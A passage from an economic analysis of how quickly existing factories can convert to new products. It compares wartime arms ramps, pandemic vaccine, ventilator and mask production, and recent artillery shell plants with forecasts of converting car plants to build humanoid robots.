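| Peak military share of output | 23% | Well over half | 14% | About 7% |
| Main sources of extra arms | Existing arms plants, converted car plants, new shipyards | Early investment, learning, forced labor | New plants | Extra shifts, reopened plants, stored weapons |
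| Time | Output still rising after 19 months | Peak in mid-1944 | Three years, with a 1954 readiness target | Fast growth for two years |
| What gave way | Prices, railroads, delivery dates | Consumption, forced workers' lives | Prices, delivery dates | Prices, interest rates, civilian employers' access to workers |

Total output grew faster in the American ramp of 1940 to 1943 than in these four, as slack alone would predict. But the programs also differed enormously in size, and a smaller program causes less disruption whatever the unemployment rate. Russia's military spending rose by a few percentage points of national output, while the American war effort took more than 40 percent by 1943.

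Full employment also meant something different in each case. By April 1917 many American workers were already making steel, rifles and powder for the Allies. Germany had been rearming since 1933. In 1950 the United States still had many of the factories, machine tools and managers from the world war that had ended five years earlier. Russia had kept a large arms industry since Soviet times. An economy whose workers are all busy making cars and kitchen stoves would have much more to convert. Reed and colleagues point out that fighting had been under way for more than two years before the United States entered either world war, and that the country could not count on having that much warning again.

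Imports and conquest filled some of the gaps in production. American troops could fight in 1918 because France and Britain supplied their guns. Germany took weapons and workers from the countries it occupied. Russia has bought electronics and machine tools from China, drones from Iran and shells from North Korea. None of this output is evidence of what each country's own economy could have produced starting near full employment.

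War damage has the opposite effect. Allied bombing disrupted German factories and railroads, so German output in 1944 was probably lower than the country's workers and machines could otherwise have achieved. Sanctions also made it harder for Russia to replace foreign machines and parts. American factories had neither problem in any of their three ramps.

Comparing new shipyards avoids some of these difficulties, since the United States had to build cargo ships quickly in both world wars. Hog Island delivered its first ship about 14 months after work began on the site in 1917. Kaiser's Oregon yard, started in early 1941 when many Americans still lacked regular jobs, took about 10 months. A shortage of workers may explain some of the difference. But Hog Island was also several times larger, its builders worked through the severe winter of 1917–18, and Kaiser's managers could learn from the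 earlier war.

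## Vaccines, ventilators and artillery shells

Between February 2022 and September 2025, the US Army spent $4.5 billion on producing 155 mm artillery shells, according to Vandiver (2026) in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. That was less than 0.01 percent of US economic output over those years. The Covid-19 pandemic also required far smaller quantities of goods than a world war. A modern economy can find enough workers for programs of this size at almost any rate of unemployment, but it may have only a few plants that can do the work. In April 2020, 14.8 percent of the American labor force was unemployed, yet hospitals were reusing masks, partly because manufacturers couldn't get enough of one kind of filter fabric.

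### Vaccine plants, old and new

Drug companies made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, roughly twice the world's annual output of all vaccines before the pandemic. Many of the doses came from plants that had been making other drugs. The table compares three existing plants with three new ones.

| Plant | What was there before | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, Kalamazoo, Michigan | Working plant for sterile injections | Spring 2020 | Shipped doses in December 2020 |
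| BioNTech, Marburg, Germany | Working drug plant | Purchase announced September 2020 | Production from February 2021, European approval in March |
| Emergent, Baltimore | Reserve plant for pandemics | Contract in June 2020 | First batches cleared in June 2021 |
| Sinovac, Beijing | New plant | Early 2020 | Built within months, in use by early 2021 |
| Biologics Manufacturing Centre, Montreal | New plant | Announced August 2020 | Building finished June 2021, no Covid vaccine by the end of 2022 |
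| Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, England | New plant, planned since 2018 | Sped up from May 2020 | Sold unfinished in April 2022 |

Pfizer's Kalamazoo plant already filled sterile vials in large numbers but lacked equipment for wrapping the vaccine's active ingredient, a strand of genetic material called messenger RNA, in tiny droplets of fat. Pfizer's German partner BioNTech bought the Marburg plant from Novartis, took on about 300 experienced employees with it, and won approval for the plant's output six months after announcing the purchase. Both plants changed products but stayed within the same specialized industry.

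Conversion took capacity from other medicines, as it had from cars in 1942. Government orders for Covid vaccines took the drug company Horizon's production slots at a contract manufacturer. As a result, Horizon ran short of Tepezza, a treatment for an eye disease, in December 2020, and patients waited until the following spring.

Emergent BioSolutions' plant should have been the best prepared, because the federal government had helped pay for it after 2012 to keep vaccine capacity in reserve. In 2020 Emergent used it to make ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with the virus used in AstraZeneca's, which ruined up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April 2021 and resumed at the end of July. Congressional investigators later found that almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had to be destroyed.

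Making two similar vaccines in one building would be risky in any plant. Emergent had also never run this plant at close to full scale, and inspectors found badly trained staff and poor cleaning. The plants in Kalamazoo and Marburg had crews who made sterile drugs every day. A reserve plant preserves the building and equipment, but its staff can't stay practiced unless the plant produces something.

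Construction may be a small part of getting a vaccine plant into production. Builders finished the Montreal plant in about ten months, but it then needed equipment tests, a license and a vaccine whose maker could transfer the process. By the time it was ready, existing plants were making more than enough vaccine. Sinovac, which already knew how to make its product, got its new plant running much faster and in time to be useful, probably because it owned its vaccine and used a method that vaccine makers had known for decades.

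Pfizer's output still depended on suppliers. Late in 2020, it cut its target for that year from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials were slow to arrive. The supply of the special fats was one concern, because the world had needed only small amounts before the pandemic and few firms could make them pure enough. Vaccine makers also competed for filters and for the sterile plastic bags that line modern mixing tanks.

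Some of the later growth in vaccine output came from plants already running. By February 2021 Pfizer was cutting the time from raw materials to finished vials from about 110 days to 60. Some of the growth was only a change in counting, because regulators let hospitals draw six doses from a vial instead of five. This raised the number of doses by 20 percent without any more vaccine being made.

### What General Motors and Ford reused

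General Motors (GM) made ventilators with Ventec, a small company near Seattle that had an approved design but could build at most a few hundred machines a month. They announced the partnership on March 20, 2020. GM cleared space in an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and delivered the first ventilators on April 17, four weeks later. By about the end of August, it had made all 30,000 ventilators in the government's $489 million order.

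Ford chose a simpler ventilator that ran on air pressure and needed no electricity. It licensed the design from Airon, a Florida firm that had been making about three a day, and worked with GE Healthcare, which knew how to test and certify medical equipment. Ford started production at a car-parts plant in Michigan about three weeks after announcing the project on March 30. It planned to make 50,000 by early July but finished around the start of September.

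Both companies reused floor space, assembly workers, production engineers and, above all, buyers who knew thousands of suppliers. Within days, GM's buyers had found sources for about 95 percent of the parts in Ventec's machine. Workers put the ventilators together at benches with hand tools and test equipment, not on car assembly lines. The change took weeks mainly because the companies didn't have to wait for large presses or special machine tools, whereas the same industry had needed many months to start making tanks or aircraft engines.

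Making ventilators displaced almost no car production, because the companies had shut their car plants in March to protect workers from infection. About 1,000 people worked on the Kokomo project, so GM could probably have staffed it during an economic boom too.

Even so, most of the machines arrived after the first wave of infections. By then doctors had learned to manage many patients without ventilators, and a large share of the new machines went into storage. Ford's simple model was also poorly suited to the sickest Covid patients, who need finely controlled breathing support. Ventilators are useful only with intensive-care nurses to attend them, and making more machines did not increase the number of nurses.

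### Masks and their filter fabric

Mask production is easy to automate. A machine draws fabric from several rolls, folds it, welds the layers together and attaches the ear loops. In March 2020 GM set up a mask line in an idle transmission plant in Warren, Michigan, and produced its first sample in less than a week. The Chinese carmaker BYD built its own mask machines in February and was making 5 million masks a day by mid-March. China's total output rose from about 20 million masks a day in early February to 116 million by the end of the month.

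The layer that stops small particles is harder to make. Manufacturers melt polypropylene, a common plastic, and blow it through rows of fine nozzles to form a web of fibers much thinner than a hair. They then give the web an electric charge that attracts particles. A production line for this meltblown fabric cost several million dollars and normally took at least five or six months to build and install.

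One tonne of the fabric makes about a million surgical masks, and a typical mask machine makes about 100,000 a day. Daily output is therefore

*masks = min(100,000 × L, 1,000,000 × F)*

where *L* is the number of mask machines, *F* is the supply of fabric in tonnes a day, and *min* means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a country has 100 machines and 10 tonnes of fabric a day. It makes 10 million masks. If converted factories add 400 machines, the country could assemble 50 million masks a day, but it still makes 10 million because it has no more fabric. The extra machines only lead mask makers to bid against one another for the same rolls.

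This is roughly what happened in China, where the price of meltblown fabric rose more than tenfold in early 2020. Small workshops rushed to make it, often badly, and officials in the city of Yangzhong closed hundreds of them that April. The state oil company Sinopec did much better, building a fabric plant in Beijing in 12 days with a first-stage output of 4 tonnes a day. Sinopec already made the plastic and could turn to Chinese machinery makers that had equipment under way, so some places can expand production of a specialized input quickly. Buyers elsewhere mostly had to wait for a few machine builders, the best known in Germany.

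Idle capacity helped the American manufacturer 3M make more N95 respirators, which filter better than surgical masks. The company had left some N95 production lines unused since earlier outbreaks, and by restarting them it doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million respirators a month between January and March 2020.

### American shells: four plants for one steel body

A 155 mm shell starts as a steel block. A metal-parts plant heats the block, forges it into a hollow body and machines it. A second plant fills the body with explosive. Before firing, the gun crew adds a fuse and a separate propellant charge. Each item comes from a different set of factories, so the formula for masks also applies to shells, but with more terms.

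The United States made about 14,000 shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. It made 36,000 in March 2026. These figures come from the Pentagon's inspector general. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) breaks down the inspector general's findings by plant.

| Metal-parts plant | Existing or new | Planned bodies per month | March 2026 |
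|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | Existing | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | Existing | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | Existing | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | New | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The plants that fill the shells had also missed their goals, which may explain why the country made 10,000 fewer complete shells than shell bodies. But the inspector general called the metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 (Army Times, 2026). Filling capacity is on course to reach 140,000 a month by December 2027, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). The three working metal-parts plants together are meant to reach only 71,000.

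So far, the existing plants have supplied the whole increase, which is only about a quarter of what the Army planned. Scranton has fallen short because it has had trouble upgrading its equipment. Its buildings are a century old, and it has to keep making shells while engineers replace the machines around its workers, which probably slows both production and the upgrade.

Mesquite failed for a different reason. Ordering the usual forging equipment piece by piece would have meant a wait much like the one that delayed arms plants in 1941. The contractor, General Dynamics, instead proposed a complete production line that a Turkish company, Repkon, already had available. Its machines spun the steel and squeezed it into shape, and were supposed to make several sizes of shell on the same equipment. But Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made of a different steel from the M795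 that the Army wanted. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 people connected with the project, found that the Army ordered three lines without seeing one make an M795.

The plant opened in May 2024. Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* reports that at the ceremony, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth was confident of reaching 100,000 shells a month by the end of that year. But the plant's presses misshaped nearly every shell body, the spinning machines cracked the steel, and robots caught fire. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. It had paid $533 million and received no usable shells. General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with conventional machines like Scranton's, partly at its own expense, and expects to start production in 2027. The Army has cut its plan for the plant to 20,000 bodies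 a month.

Mesquite counts as a new plant under the sorting rule, but its main trouble was retooling. Engineers could not adapt a line to a shell that was only slightly heavier and longer. Mesquite is therefore weak evidence against new plants in general, but strong evidence that a similar product doesn't guarantee a quick conversion. Officials had called the project "high-risk, high-reward". Taking that risk on one line might have been reasonable when other factories were already years from their targets, but ordering three untested lines was harder to justify.

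New filling plants have gone better, though not quickly. *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* reports that one opened in Parsons, Kansas, in April 2026. Another will replace a line in Iowa that dates from the Second World War. The Army awarded the $635 million contract for it in August 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*), and builders broke ground 11 months later, on July 15 (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). In the early 1940s, the average shell-loading plant was finished in less than 11 months. The wait is longer now partly because the contract includes the design work and the plant will be far more automated, but also because the U.S. Army is not itself at war with Russia.

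### Europe's shells and the chemistry behind them

The European Union aimed to be able to make 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025, or about 167,000 a month. In February 2026 its defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026) that Europe was making more than that. Three months earlier, Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025) had reported a forecast that Europe would not reach 2 million a year until 2027.

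Such totals may overstate actual output. In 2024 the European Commission said annual capacity would reach 1.4 to 1.7 million shells by the end of that year. Šotová, Barca and Flis (2024), journalists who investigated the claim, estimated actual output at about a third of that, or at most 600,000 a year (50,000 a month). Output has risen since, but no published count of finished shells confirms 167,000 a month. According to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a running record of plants and contracts, deliveries in November 2026 were still far below announced capacities.

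The German arms maker Rheinmetall has the largest program. It built its new plant at Unterlüß, in northern Germany, beside its existing works and firing range. Rheinmetall broke ground in February 2024 and began test production about 15 months later. When the plant opened in August 2025, the company planned to make 25,000 shells that year, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027, according to Fiorenza (2025), in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*.

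The plant had sent its first shells to Ukraine by July 2026, 29 months after ground-breaking. Rheinmetall's *From Unterlüß to the Ukraine* (2026) describes the order as a "low five-figure" number of shells, all due by the end of the year. Other customers may also have received shells, so the order doesn't show the plant's full output. Still, Unterlüß has done far better than Mesquite, and Rheinmetall had the advantage of making its own shell at a site where it already made ammunition.

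In November 2026 Rheinmetall lowered its company-wide goal from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, as Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reports. Weaker demand may be part of the reason, since orders at its weapons and ammunition division had fallen by 6 percent. The company had also warned that customers would probably be late accepting batches of artillery ammunition. Its planned shell factory in Ukraine faces closure after more than two and a half years without producing a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

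Expanding an existing plant can take years too. Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026) reports that the French government's timetable has the works at La Chapelle-Saint-Ursin going from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 by 2029. Russia, by contrast, raised its output in 2022 and 2023 mainly by restarting idle plants, as the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service notes. Western Europe had few idle plants to restart.

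European companies have expanded the forging of shell bodies faster than the production of the filling and propellant. The filling is usually TNT or a similar explosive. The propellant consists largely of nitrocellulose, which chemical plants make by treating cotton or wood fiber with nitric acid. These plants need special safety permits and a wide empty zone around them, so a city machine shop can't do this work, even with skilled staff.

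Nitro-Chem's plant in Bydgoszcz, Poland, makes about 10,000 tonnes of TNT a year and is one of very few large producers in NATO. The American M795 shell holds about 10.8 kilograms of TNT, so filling 100,000 a month would take roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, which is more than Nitro-Chem makes, even without counting European shells. Some shells use other explosives, and the United States has other suppliers, so the real gap is smaller. But the country closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s and is only now building another. ProPublica reports that the $435 million contract for the new plant went, without competition, to a company that Repkon's chief executive had helped to found.

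European governments recognized the problem early. In 2024 the EU divided about €500 million among 31 ammunition projects, with roughly three-quarters going to explosives and powder. The goals included producing 10,000 more tonnes of powder a year, enough for 1.3 million shells (Eunews, 2024). The Norwegian explosives maker Chemring Nobel received €66.7 million to more than double its capacity (European Commission, 2025). But such plants take time, and in 2026 arms makers were still commonly waiting 12 to 24 months for propellants and explosives.

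The shortage can then move further up the supply chain. Explosives and propellant plants need concentrated nitric acid, and researchers at Imperial College London found that British chemical companies closed twice as fast in 2025 as in 2020. Großwald considers it uncertain whether the explosives factories that Europe is now building will have enough acid and similar chemicals. A planner who checks only the assembly line's direct suppliers may therefore pay for an explosives or propellant plant that lacks the raw materials to operate.

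### Arranging conversion in advance

In December 2025 Congress created a legal framework for converting factories in a future war. It set up the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a list of commercial manufacturers willing to switch to military products in a crisis. The Department of War's *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network (CRMN)* explains that companies can register their interest on a government website. However, a company on the list may have no drawings, no certified process and no machines that suit the product.

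The House Appropriations Committee proposed $131 million for the network, which Wanek considers too little to make a lasting difference to capacity. That is about a quarter of what the Army paid for Mesquite. It could pay for surveys, drawings and small trial orders, like the "educational orders" of the 1930s, but not for many presses. Wanek expects such programs to be expensive at first, though they may still be cheaper than building everything new. He suggests having network members make simple products in full and work as subcontractors on complicated ones.

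Military products that closely resemble civilian ones are the natural candidates for factory conversion. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) calculated how long American industry would need to replace the armed forces' stocks of major weapons. The average was 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years at the fastest rates existing plants could reach. Wheeled vehicles and communications equipment would take less time than purely military systems. These estimates show where civilian industry might help, but they don't measure how fast it could convert, because they are based on arms makers' existing production lines.

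The Army also aims to turn depots and arsenals of its own that once made tank parts and shells into a network of drone plants, through its SkyFoundry program, according to *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025). Small drones are quick to assemble, but many of their motors, magnets and batteries come from China, so new assembly plants alone would not end the dependence on Chinese parts.

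In 2026 the Pentagon held talks with carmakers about weapons production. As a result, GM's defense subsidiary and Lockheed Martin are in the early stages of working together to apply car-making methods to munitions. Lockheed makes the PAC-3 interceptor missiles for the Patriot air-defense system, and it plans to raise output of the newest version from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Car engineers may well be able to speed up assembly, but the missile's solid-fuel rocket motor is scarcer than assembly capacity. It had a single American supplier until the government made agreements with a second in August 2026. Each interceptor also carries 180 tiny motors for steering. A new supplier has to prove that its motors work reliably before Lockheed can use them, and spare assembly space does not shorten the testing.

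European carmakers have more spare plants to offer because their sales have been weak. In 2025 Volkswagen was looking for a new use for its Osnabrück factory, where it plans to stop making cars in 2027, and Rheinmetall's chief executive called the site well suited to military work. Rheinmetall also announced that it would shift its own car-parts plants in Berlin and Neuss toward defense products. Renault agreed in early 2026 to help a French company build drones. None of these plans and agreements has a record of weapons deliveries yet.

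Workers can sometimes switch to arms production more easily than their factories can. In 2024 Rheinmetall and the car-parts maker Continental agreed that up to 100 employees from a Continental plant due to close in Gifhorn could take jobs at Unterlüß, about an hour's drive away. Continental's machines for making brake parts would have been of little use for making shells, but Rheinmetall was building a specialized plant nearby and needed people who knew factory work.

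## What an AI-driven expansion could convert and what it would have to build

American carmakers switched almost entirely from civilian to war work between 1940 and mid-1942. Some forecasters infer from this that car factories could switch just as quickly to humanoid robots, once AI can control them well enough to do most manual jobs. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) estimates that converted car factories could produce about a billion robots a year, and could perhaps reach that rate within five years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

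### From 90 million cars to a billion robots

Todd's calculation compares cars and robots by weight:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
2. A converted factory turns out half as many kilograms of robots as it did of cars, which gives 67.5 billion kilograms.
3. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the factories could make 844 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

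By this method, factory space that made one car would make more than nine robots. Todd gives this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it is. Weight is a crude guide, because much of a car's weight is pressed steel and glass, while a robot has dozens of motors, gears and sensors in a small frame. Todd later agreed that a kilogram of robot might need about twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, which would halve the number of robots.

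An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a factory where Agility Robotics hopes to build 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. They assume it will reach 60 percent of that target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars a year per square foot, so a converted factory would make slightly fewer robots than it had made cars. Converting every car factory in the world would yield about 81 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Even this may be optimistic, since RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

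Both methods assume that all the world's car plants can convert. The table shows the results if only 15 to 50 percent can, which is the range of estimates made for Detroit before Pearl Harbor.

| Share of car plants converted | Robots a year, by weight | By weight, with twice the processing | By floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 844 million | 422 million | 81 million |
| 50% | 422 million | 211 million | 41 million |
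| 15% | 127 million | 63 million | 12 million |

Todd does not explain what the 50 percent efficiency in the second step covers. If it already allows for factories that can't convert, the first column counts that loss twice, and converting 15 percent of plants would give 253 million robots. The range of convertible shares comes from estimates about weapons, so it only illustrates how much the answer could change. Within this range, the choice between weight and floor space affects the answer more than the convertible share does.

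### Could it happen in five years?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Todd to look more closely at the step from car factories to robots, and offered some guesses. Kokotajlo thought that if people ran the whole project like the war effort, output could grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He based this on a quick look at combat aircraft, whose output seemed to have risen tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) directed everything, he expected output to reach a billion robots a year within about a year. He thought it might need only a week to study the leading robot and car companies' records and plan a refit, though the refit itself would take six months.

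Todd broadly agreed about the version run by people, but replied that growing tenfold a year for five years was more than the United States had managed in the war. In the Federal Reserve index, American aircraft output never rose more than 2.7-fold in a year. The next table shows how long a 100,000-fold increase, from 10,000 to a billion, would take at the growth rates Denain and Rivière compiled for several ramps.

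| Ramp | Growth per year | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65-fold | 7.5 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47-fold | 7.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 11 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91-fold | 18 |
| US and European artillery shells, since 2022 | 1.7-fold | 22 |

None of these industries sustained such growth for anywhere near seven years. But none made a product that could help build more of itself, and wartime demand had a limit, whereas demand for cheap robot labor might not reach one for a long time. Todd expects a robot to cost about $10,000 after production has grown a thousandfold. If it worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost 40 cents an hour.

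Todd expects the increase to take much longer if car factories aren't converted. It would take 17 years if output doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years, and 44 years if it grew 30 percent a year, as many large companies have managed. Converted factories therefore account for most of the difference between Todd's fast and slow cases. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

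The war is weaker evidence for conversion than Todd's comparison suggests. In October 1941, carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new plants, and the synthetic rubber industry, the fastest in the table, consisted of new plants. A humanoid robot is also probably more like an aircraft engine than an army truck, which was much easier for car plants to make. One reader of Todd's original post argued that factory space rarely limits output. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and robots need finer tolerances than cars and time to calibrate every joint. The reader compared them to surgical robots and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

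### Idle car plants and scarce gears

Carmakers have a lot of unused capacity. American car and light-truck plants used 57.8 percent of their capacity in the last quarter of 2025 and 61.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. China's car industry used 70.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to official statistics cited in MarkLines' *China’s automotive manufacturing capacity utilization rate reaches 70.8% in Q2 2026* (2026). The rate for all Chinese industry was 73 percent, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as a six-year low.

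Europe has no equally simple figure. El Español's *El sobrecoste de la industria europea* (2026) reports that 15 car plants are running below 60 percent of capacity. *El 42% de la capacidad industrial del automóvil europeo en riesgo* (2026) reports that 42 percent of European carmakers' capacity is underused and at risk of closure. The underused plants are still making cars, so less than 42 percent of capacity is idle.

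Chinese factories made 31.2 million vehicles in the first 11 months of 2025, according to China Daily, a rate of about 34 million a year. They were running at 70.8 percent of capacity, so they could have made about 14 million more a year. American plants build around 10 million cars and light trucks a year and could build about 6 million more. These figures mix different dates, and the Chinese capacity rate includes parts makers, but they suggest unused capacity for about 20 million cars a year. That is enough for 18 million robots a year by floor space, or almost 190 million by Todd's weight method.

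Parts would run out long before factory space. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. There would be enough torque sensors for 1.25 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest part limits output, as filter fabric did for masks, so converting more car plants would not increase robot production until the gear makers expanded.

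Denain and Rivière expect that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the supply of reducers would grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030. They think the world could then clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates assume that people run the expansion and that the robots don't have very dexterous hands. Such hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Todd's 844 million robots would need about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, almost 1,700 times current output.

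Car buyers would therefore lose little at first. The first 10 million robots a year could be built in spare factory space, although carmakers would have to free it up. A plant at 60 percent of capacity usually runs fewer shifts or a slower line rather than leaving 40 percent of the building empty. To empty a factory, the company has to move that factory's car production to other plants, much as Walter Reuther proposed in 1940.

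Some car plants are due to close anyway. Ford will close its Cologne plant in mid-2028, cutting about 2,300 jobs, according to Slashdot's *Ford To End Car Production In Germany After Nearly a Century* (2026). But robot makers may not get such plants cheaply, because Chinese carmakers also want them. *China's EV giants are breathing new life into Europe's ailing car industry* (Savic, 2026) describes how companies such as Chery and SAIC are investing in new European plants and reviving old ones.

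If robot makers needed all the world's car plants, people would lose 90 million new cars a year. Drivers could soften the loss for the first year or two by keeping old cars longer, as Americans did from 1942 to 1945, but it would grow as those cars wore out. The supply of trucks and vans would also fall if their makers converted.

The time saved by conversion depends on the country. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant can retool in 6 to 10 months, while a new plant in most Western countries takes at least two years. In China a new plant usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9, so conversion saves little or no time there. Their main American example is Ford's plant in Louisville, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from gasoline to electric vehicles. A switch from vehicles to robots could well take longer because the products are less alike.

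### Tesla's robot line at Fremont

Tesla is planning a small-scale version of the conversion that Todd describes. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would stop making its Model S and Model X cars in the second quarter and use their space in the Fremont, California, factory to build its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla planned to start production before the end of the year and eventually make a million robots a year there. If Tesla kept to that schedule, the refit would take six to nine months, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate.

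Tesla had listed the capacity of the two car lines as 100,000 vehicles a year, so the plan amounts to ten robots for each car. That is close to Todd's ratio of nine to one and far from the one to one that RoboFab's floor space implies. At the density Denain and Rivière assume for RoboFab, which is 60 percent of Agility's target, a million robots a year would need more than 11 million square feet, about twice the size of the entire Fremont factory. Tesla's goal shows that a large carmaker is aiming for a ratio similar to Todd's, but it doesn't confirm that the ratio is achievable.

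The lines were also running far below capacity. In 2025 Tesla delivered only about 51,000 of its less popular models, including the S, the X and the Cybertruck. By the sorting rule used here, more than half of the Fremont conversion counts as slack, and buyers lost few cars to it.

Musk said that almost nothing in Tesla's Optimus robot came from the company's existing supply chain, so production would grow slowly at first. Tesla had hoped to build several thousand in 2025 and fell far short. The car factory provides a building, power connections, trained workers and engineers, but not the robot's hands or gears.

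### Full employment and the supply of workers

The United States has far fewer spare workers now than it had in 1940. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, according to official figures collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That is 4.0 percent of the labor force, compared with 14.6 percent in 1940. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. The economist Carl Weinberg, quoted in the article, thinks the economy is "either at or very near full employment."

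American factories could raise output a little without adding capacity. They used 75.9 percent of their capacity in September 2026, slightly below the long-run average of 78.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Returning to the 84.6 percent they reached in the 1994–95 boom would raise output by 11 percent. Steelmakers had a far larger share of their capacity idle in the late 1930s.

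A robot industry of moderate size would not need many of these workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. RoboFab is planned to have 500 employees in 70,000 square feet, and the same number of workers per square foot would bring the total to almost 800,000. That is about a ninth of the number of unemployed Americans, though it leaves out the people who would make the parts. Slack explained less than a tenth of the growth in wartime aircraft output, so output of a single product can grow fast without much of it.

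Building 844 million robots a year, the scale Todd describes, would cost $8.4 trillion at $10,000 each, or about 7 percent of current world output. American military spending rose by a slightly larger share of national output during the Korean War without reducing civilian output. But the $10,000 price assumes that mass production has already made robots cheap. At today's price of about $100,000, the same number would cost more than half of world output, so nobody could buy that many.

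The strongest reason to expect fast growth at full employment is that advanced AI could supply labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in three stages. Each stage rests on a different assumption about existing factories.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Role of existing plant |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People following AI advice | People make much more with it |
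| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Companies turn it over to robot production, then build more |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | It may help build the first machines, then matters little |

In the first stage, workers might wear phones or cameras so that an AI can watch and advise them. The AI could also reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such advice could double individual workers' output, that better organization could triple output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these gains multiply to twelvefold, which they round down to about tenfold. They describe their note as rough and have limited confidence in it.

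A tenfold gain looks too high for factories that keep their present machines. Doubling the number of workers without adding plant would raise output by about 62 percent, if labor has Field's weight of 0.7. The tripling comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but the best firms may also have better equipment and products, which other firms can't get from advice. Wartime aircraft plants raised total factor productivity by only about 35 percent. Their managers had no adviser watching every worker, so larger gains are possible, but much of the tenfold increase would probably require new equipment.

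The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how soon their number could double:

- **The output of existing capital.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. If everything they made were more plant and equipment, it would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
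- **The time a robot takes to earn its own cost.** A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robots would also have to build new factories, which cost more if they must pay off quickly. This lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human office work shorten it again to about a year.

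Existing factories matter most at the start of this stage, when there are few robots and companies can increase production by switching more factories to making them. Companies need to build everything from scratch only later. Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd's article for this step, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence that car factories can convert. Davidson and Hadshar's first method also treats all factories as interchangeable. A bakery and a chip plant both count as capital that could make more capital, although neither could make the other's equipment.

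In the third stage, tiny machines would build more of themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the fastest possible doubling might take days or weeks. This comparison is very little evidence of how quickly anyone could get from today's factories to such machines.

### Displaced office workers and robot labor

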